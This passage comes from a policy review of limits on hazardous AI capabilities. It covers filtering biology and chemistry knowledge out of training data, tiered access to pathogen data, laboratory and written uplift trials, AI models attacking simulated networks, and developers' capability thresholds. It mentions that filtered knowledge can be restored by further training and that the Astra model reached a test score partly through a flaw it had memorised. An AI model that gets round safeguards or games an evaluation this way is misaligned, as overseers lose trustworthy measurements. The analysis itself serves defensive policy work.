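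Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight into the training data. The researchers could discard the rest or pass them to a classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, that judged whether each document was really about the hazardous topics. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

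The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it. The models used the same amount of text and were otherwise alike, so differences in their scores should mostly come from the filtering.

The models were hard to test because a model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They measured ordinary knowledge with common tests of school subjects, reasoning and reading.

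The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On multiple choice, they beat chance but did worse than the unfiltered model. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on related biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, though O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little training in absolute terms.

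The experiment shows that a developer can keep a body of factual knowledge largely out of a model at low cost, although the models were weak by commercial standards and the questions tested only facts, which are just part of what an attacker would need. Filtering seems much less useful against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers suggest this may be because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

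### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic tried filtering on a wider subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the filtered model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was

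(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

The company correctly describes this as a 33% reduction, but it amounts to only about three fewer right answers per hundred questions, because the unfiltered model had little such knowledge to begin with. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, while results in mathematics were noisy.

The study's findings about classifiers are perhaps more useful. The team compared six ways of recognising hazardous documents, using examples written by an AI model because no labelled documents were available. The best method used a large model and scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. The team instead used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

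When Chen and colleagues added the large model to recheck what the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial examples. Adding a list of hazardous names didn't consistently help either. A developer who tests filters only on artificial documents could therefore choose the wrong one, so a filter is best judged by what the trained model knows.

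### Viruses left out of biology models

Developers of specialised biology models have a simpler task, because they can select training data by organism. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA, trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its developers applied a taxonomic list to the training data, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi.

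*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then performed poorly at predicting how changes to human viruses affect their fitness. The developers wanted this result, but nobody trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the missing genomes included, so it's hard to say how much of the weakness came from the exclusion.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with another family of biology models. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that either included or excluded viral proteins. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones improved only about 36% as much, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral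 proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

Excluding a narrow set of proteins from the training data achieved much of the effect of a broad exclusion. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out proteins from human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the data. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but reduced the models' skill with viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. This result favors a short list, but most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and for several others it was close to zero or too uncertain to judge. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, which nobody yet knows how to translate into a risk of harm.

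### Larger models

In 2026 several teams found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though a more capable model might have been better able to work out what it hadn't read. In the protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened because the unfiltered ones improved faster with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested removing individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents, reported the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reported it up to 5 billion parameters.

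These results are encouraging, but the models tested were far smaller than a frontier model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the biggest of them.

Roland and colleagues also offer an alternative to discarding the knowledge. During training, they steer most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, which a developer can later remove. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. A developer could publish the version without virology and keep the full one for checked users, which would be a form of managed access.

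### What a filter can't do

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. The user already has the passage, so the model adds less than it would by supplying the facts itself, but it could still explain a difficult paper to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it. The host of a closed model can use this ability to help trusted users by keeping sensitive documents in a separate library that the model can access only for them.

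General knowledge can also fill part of the gap. In a small experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories with one topic left out. It still wrote about that topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because stories on different topics have so much in common. General knowledge probably helps in science too, though how much depends on the task. Filtering harmed the protein models' predictions of a virus's fitness more than their predictions of whether its proteins were stable. Stability may follow rules that a model can learn from other proteins.

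Some of what a filter removes is useful. In the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list alone discarded 9.4% of documents, whereas the list and classifier together discarded 5.0%. The classifier therefore accepted nearly half of the documents the keywords caught. The tests of ordinary knowledge may also understate how much useful knowledge the model loses. The team left virology out of its ordinary biology score because the subject overlaps so much with the hazardous questions. That score therefore would not reflect a loss of usefulness to virologists, which might even count as a success.

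Filters also miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses knowledge of a subject, notes that any document its classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data. Its experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, in models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

Someone who has suitable data can restore most of what filtering removed, and in the experiments so far this took little computing. Obtaining the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the stand-in documents and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. A filter also creates an attention hazard by gathering the most worrying documents in one place. As a precaution, the team published its models but kept the removed documents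 private.

Finally, if one developer filters carefully and a competitor publishes a comparable model trained on unfiltered data, users can download the competitor's. Outsiders also can't tell how thorough developers' filters are. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

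### Graded access to new data

All developers would face the same limit if the most hazardous data never became public. Bloomfield and colleagues propose this for a small part of biology, with the support of more than 100 researchers, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Their proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model might learn from them:

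| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much a user can download |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, persist or escape detection | Proof of identity |
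| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening of users in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already use a system like this, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Researchers also could not take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

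The scheme has most of the parts of a chemical schedule. Its categories carry graded duties, and the final rules could specify the virus family, the properties measured and the quantity of data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and revise them regularly. The rules would apply to every scientist, including those without government grants, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal.

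Unlike a list of published facts, the rules would cover only new data, which scientists would classify before collecting them. At that point there is one laboratory with an address to regulate, as there is for thiodiglycol.

Secure environments also keep the number of holders low. Suppose again that each holder has a 1% chance of leaking per year. If 200 laboratories download a dataset, the first leak comes after six months on average. If five institutions hold it and everyone else sends them code to run, the average is 20 years. The five might attract more thieves because they are well known, but each one's risk would have to be 40 times as high to cancel the advantage.

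It is less certain whether the levels cover the right data. So much viral sequence data is already public that restricting new sequences at level 1 would probably achieve little. The higher levels look more promising because they cover functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or a mutation does. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) identifies a shortage of such data as one of the limits on biology models. Maiwald and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the proposal, found that filtering mostly affected the virus families they had excluded, which suggests that a model can't easily learn about one family from another. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they say the levels will need revision if that becomes common.

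The wording of the levels also needs work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the "reasonably anticipated" standard in American research policy, but each of their own levels above 0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They leave the board to turn that phrase into objective rules, which is the difficult part of writing any list.

Supporters of open science worry more about delay. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect AI tools for biology to keep needing large datasets, so restrictions will affect useful models as well as dangerous ones. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026), Judd, who also favours managed access, says American biological data are already so scattered and incompatible that research suffers. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months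 to answer a request. They want guaranteed deadlines, and public money for secure computing so that small laboratories can comply.

An outbreak would be the hardest test of the proposal, which would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), whose author admires the scheme, doubts that officials could do this in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using such data well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Officials would have had to decide while nobody knew how serious the disease was. An exception that starts automatically when health authorities report a new human outbreak, and that the board could later cancel, would avoid most of this delay. It would also release some data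 that the board would have preferred to restrict, and cancelling the exception wouldn't undo their release.

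## Trials of whether information and AI help are enough to cause harm

Filtering a model's training data helps only if attackers lack knowledge. If they also need materials or practical skill, a list that controls the materials remains useful after the knowledge has spread. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people AI help and observing what they can do. In biology, the help has so far improved written answers much more than laboratory work. Hacking involves no laboratory work, and AI models have completed whole simulated attacks by themselves.

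### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In 2025 AI models began to beat specialists on written tests of practical biology. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on hard troubleshooting questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. These scores don't measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with AI than with other sources. A beginner may not notice what has gone wrong with an experiment, let alone describe it well enough to get good advice.

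Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

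The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. A difference of one person could easily be chance.

The AI group did somewhat better by other measures. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that AI helped modestly, but the interval includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling of the likelihood of success.

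The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which also had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies helped design and run the trial. The researchers declare no competing interests. They registered the main outcome in advance and published their code, so a funder would have had little room to shape the result. They did lower the pass mark for the virus task after the study ended, but before they knew which results came from which group.

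### How much the trial can rule out

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". For the main outcome, that confidence should be fairly low. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

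The completion rates also don't estimate an attacker's chances. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory and obtain the materials himself, but he could work longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the participants could do. For control lists, the most important difference is that participants were given the materials. The trial shows that lack of skill stopped most novices even with materials supplied, but it couldn't test how well withholding materials works.

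Some of the failures came from the models' mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had apparently asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones, and a few others chose the wrong method. Only 29 took an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical part was as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) that the material requests alone suggested.

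According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The reanalysis comes from RAND and SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the virology test, and two of its contributors had helped with or commented on the original trial. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose the right approach were probably also more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the trial's result as a fixed limit on what novices can do with AI.

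Newer models may also help more because people learn to use them better. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells might have got them better advice. But people who uploaded more images, or used the models more overall, were not clearly better at growing cells, so it is uncertain how much training in AI use would help.

The trial is hard to repeat quickly. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, a researcher who helped to run the trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four frontier models in that time. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and using written tests in between. He accepts that this works only when a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, and DeepSeek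 V4 Pro, an open-weight model that matches the trial's strongest OpenAI model, came out only two months after Hong and colleagues published.

### Larger gains on paper

AI helps people much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

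The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on the virology troubleshooting test of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices were therefore missing much of what current models can offer. A better interface or more trust in the model could increase uplift even if the model did not improve. But more trust would have made novices do worse in the DNA task, where the model's advice was often wrong.

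The study by Zhang and colleagues also has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written problems, and another 47 did the coding ones. Everyone knew whether they were supposed to benefit from AI, and a few found some of the questions online. Scale AI, where the two lead researchers worked, does business with AI developers, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Zhang has since joined OpenAI. Which result a developer would have preferred is unclear, since high uplift makes a model look both capable and dangerous.

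Developers run similar studies, usually by asking people to plan a harmful project on paper and having experts grade the plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The help that novices got from Anthropic's 2025 models in trials contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, though Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

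These studies suggest that uplift on written tasks has grown, and that both trained people and novices benefit. They are harder to rely on than Hong's trial because the company chooses the tasks and decides what to publish. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory, and Anthropic tested biologists on written tasks, but there seems to be no public trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory. This gap is important because a lack of basic skills stopped the novices, and trained biologists already have those skills.

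The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reaches no firm conclusion. It says that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, but that it is difficult to determine how far material barriers still hold people back.

### Skill as a barrier

The usual explanation for why success on paper does not carry over to the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. Past cases offer some support for this. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths, though it did kill people with the nerve agent sarin. By contrast, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at an army laboratory.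 He died before prosecutors could charge him.

The army scientist's job gave him access to a listed organism, so the comparison can't separate the effect of his skill from the effect of that access. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology. Attacks could therefore be rare because they are difficult or because few people attempt them.

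In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” covers several different skills. Some of it is muscle memory, such as handling small volumes of liquid, which a novice can learn in weeks without a teacher. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year.

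Hong's trial supports both sides of this dispute. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet only about one person in 15 finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. Basic technique seems to be a weak barrier, and combining many steps a stronger one. Jia and colleagues, who also work for SecureBio, call laboratory inexperience a poor security strategy. They probably understate the difficulty of combining steps, but their warning applies well to anyone who already has a biology degree.

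Written advice conveys some skills better than others. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. AI may be better at supplying expert judgement that people could write down. But they seldom do, so models have few examples to learn from. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, note that chemistry datasets rarely record failed experiments or the reasoning behind routine laboratory work. A model trained on published successes has less information to draw on when a beginner's experiment fails, though users' conversations could gradually supply what is missing.

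### Why a long project can be both fragile and repairable

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the argument from difficulty with arithmetic. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%.

Making one step certain would only double this, so an AI that helps with planning and nothing else changes little. However, the same arithmetic makes modest help with every step important. If AI raised each chance from 50% to 70%, which is about the 1.4-fold gain that the trial estimated for a typical task, the total would rise about tenfold to

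0.7^7 ≈ 8%.

The calculation also assumes that people try each step only once. If each step has a 50% chance of success, someone who can try it five times has a 97% chance of getting through it, and about an 80% chance of completing all seven. To do this, they must recognise each failure, which AI troubleshooting could help with, and have enough material for all those attempts.

A control on materials can be valuable for that reason. Suppose that an attacker would otherwise have an 80% chance of success, but also needs something from a supplier who checks customers and has a one in ten chance of getting it. His overall chance falls to 8%, and no improvement in his skills could raise it above 10%. These numbers are invented, and one supplier's refusal achieves little if another doesn't check. But a list can become more important as AI spreads skill, provided it covers something the attacker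 can't do without.

### Laboratories that do the handwork

Automation could remove the need for skill instead of teaching it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one in which a machine chooses experiments, carries them out and uses the results to choose the next ones, but only within a defined area of work. King, who built some of the first robot scientists, is optimistic about the technology but still rates people above AI in tacit experimental understanding.

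Luhachack and colleagues describe these laboratories as complex and dependent on the particular use. They think the greatest change may come from connecting AI agents to cloud laboratories, since an agent could turn a broad goal into instructions that machines carry out. The customer would then need little skill but would depend on a company that regulators can oversee.

There is still little evidence that AI can run laboratory work without people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to modify harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulation is useful for testing plans, but it contains only the failures its designers thought to include, and tacit knowledge is largely about the failures they left out. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public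 evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

### Hacking has no materials to control

A hacker needs a computer and a target he can reach. Computers are too common to control like weapon ingredients, and the model that advises the hacker can also run the commands. In hacking, this largely removes the gap between what a model can explain and what a beginner can do by hand, which mattered a great deal in Hong's trial.

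In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. To complete all 32 steps 30% of the time, a model has to get through each step about 96% of the time on average, including any retries. A long chain of steps is a much weaker obstacle in a cyberattack than in biology, because a model can detect a failed command at once and try another within seconds.

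These results come from a test range without defenders, where a failed attempt costs nothing. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose that half of all failures do, and that the defenders then shut the attacker out for good. His chance of ever succeeding falls to

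0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%,

and active defenders would probably also reduce the 30%. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can move on to the next, however, so the test range is a better guide to the danger for small, poorly defended organisations than for a bank.

### Where a list still covers a necessary step

Whether a material list keeps its value depends on what an attacker still has to get from somebody else once he has the knowledge:

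| Hazard | What the attacker still needs | Does a material list cover a necessary step? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Nuclear material, a large industry and expert staff | Yes |
| Known nerve agents | Precursors, equipment and skill | Usually, unless he finds a route that avoids listed precursors |
| Viruses that he can't collect from nature | A sample or made-to-order DNA, and laboratory skill | Yes, if laboratories guard samples and DNA suppliers check orders |
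| Organisms and toxins found in nature | A natural source, and skill in producing and spreading the agent | Only in part, since he may not need a supplier |
| Hacking | A computer and a target with a flaw | No |

Better AI would change the most for viruses. Lack of skill has helped keep people from making them, and the trials suggest that AI may lower that barrier before it affects the supply of samples and DNA. Supply controls would then have to stop people who now fail in the laboratory, but most DNA suppliers have no screening that outsiders can identify. For organisms that live in soil or toxins that plants make, fewer steps go through a supplier, so it would be harder for a list to make up for the loss of the skill barrier.

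## Rules that name capabilities instead of items

Hackers don't need any listed materials, so a rule against AI-assisted hacking has to apply to the AI model itself. The leading developers have written such rules for their own models. They set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, and add safeguards when a model reaches it. A threshold doesn't name a product, so a developer can't evade it by slightly retraining a model, the way a drug seller can evade a drug schedule by altering a molecule. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows inspections of plants that make no listed chemical but could easily start making one.

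### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for a model's hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model at High to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model in February 2026, explains how the company uses a threat to decide whether to rate a model's hacking ability High. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI looked at past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by these routes and found that all of them had required three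 skills: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or stay hidden.

OpenAI then chose a test for each skill. It used professional-level hacking puzzles for finding flaws, simulated networks for complete attacks, and real flaws in web applications for consistency. A model had to do well on all three to count as High, but OpenAI didn't consider that sufficient, because the puzzles follow scripted paths and nobody defends the simulated networks.

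GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles, and it scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. The clearest gain was on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the predecessor passed 8. But one success in 16 attempts was enough for a pass. A model with only a 5% chance per attempt would pass a scenario

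1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

of the time, so these results say little about reliability.

Outside testing gave weaker support. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.3-Codex better than its predecessor at simulated network attacks but no better at finding and exploiting flaws. The model also solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in another Irregular test. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence and treated the model as High because it couldn't rule the ability out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and wrote that the model "hits" the level. A threshold that applies whenever a company can't rule an ability out is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, because it triggers earlier than one that requires proof.

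The rating led OpenAI to add refusal training, automated monitoring, and identity checks for people who often use the riskiest functions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, advises on which safeguards are enough.

### Astra and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security rules. By 1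 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra did cross the threshold.

The tests from February were no longer much use. OpenAI had retired the puzzles and the web applications because of saturation, which means that models score too high for the results to show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a newer public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of that score probably came from memory. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

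The strongest evidence came from longer trials. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

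Irregular tested Astra too, on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Those seven failures are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem, because if Astra had a 35% chance of solving each challenge, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). Irregular also predicted difficulty poorly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges and 17% of the "Hard" ones.

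Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends on what "hardened" and "many" mean. OpenAI describes two hardened targets that Astra defeated in its own trials, and it isn't clear that two counts as many. Despite this uncertainty, the company was probably right to apply the higher level. Wrongly rating Astra Critical would mainly have caused delay and inconvenience, whereas under a mistaken High rating, OpenAI's policy would not have required safeguards during development.

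### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

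The decision rested on trials with people and on automated tests, most of which Anthropic ran itself. The card has a section on outside testing for the risk that AI will automate AI research, but no such section for chemical and biological risk. This gap is significant because nobody can directly measure whether a model could replace a rare expert. Anthropic has to judge that from partial evidence, which an outside reviewer might weigh differently.

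Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, says the earlier text covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams that had expert backing. The new text requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But if the tracker's summary is accurate, a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing its experts might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

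OpenAI draws a similar line between novices with known threats, at High, and experts with new ones, at Critical. It rates Astra as High in biology. Its four tests for that level compare the model with human experts, and Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
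|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. Counting them that way is cautious, but it means better refusal training can raise a model's measured danger without adding to its knowledge. OpenAI accepts that such written tests are indirect and says laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

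### Testing biology models without a list of pathogens

In biology, models that learn from genetic sequences or protein structures are part of the problem, along with general chatbots. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should test what these models can do instead of whether they can handle particular pathogens. They repeat Millett and colleagues' criticism of species lists and add that a list can create a false sense of security, because people stop looking for hazards that aren't on it.

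Their alternative starts from the outcomes that American policy on dual-use research already treats as worrying. They describe what an AI model would have to do to bring each one about:

- It could design changes that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.
- It could help a pathogen to survive longer in the environment, escape detection, or resist medicines and immunity.
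- It could design new toxins, or make a particular population more susceptible.
- It could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen from scratch, or help them to get one past the checks on DNA orders.

Pannu and colleagues would start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic. When they wrote in 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their examples, designing viral variants that evade immunity. They want developers to decide in advance how much ability is unacceptable and how to respond if a model reaches that level, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the result.

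Testing these abilities directly would be dangerous, since the surest way to find out whether a designed virus works is to make it. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing harmless proxies instead, as OpenAI does for the Critical level in biology. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used to deliver genes will assemble. In another, it predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra fell short on all four tests. It came closest on the gene-delivery test, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

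These results are reassuring only if the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI set three of the four after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says this was difficult. It's also unclear how much skill at a proxy task would carry over to work with a dangerous virus.

Pannu and colleagues' capabilities still form a list, which they call illustrative. The list keeps the kinds of experiment from the older American policy but drops the organisms. It can therefore cover an unlisted species, but it would still miss a harmful outcome that nobody has thought of. Like Millett and colleagues, they would keep species lists for controlling whole organisms.

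### Telling the people who need to know

A threshold is more useful if people outside the company learn when a model crosses it. Proposals for coordinated reporting adapt the way security researchers disclose software flaws. A developer or researcher who found a dangerous ability would privately tell a designated government office. Before the ability became widely known, that office would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare for it.

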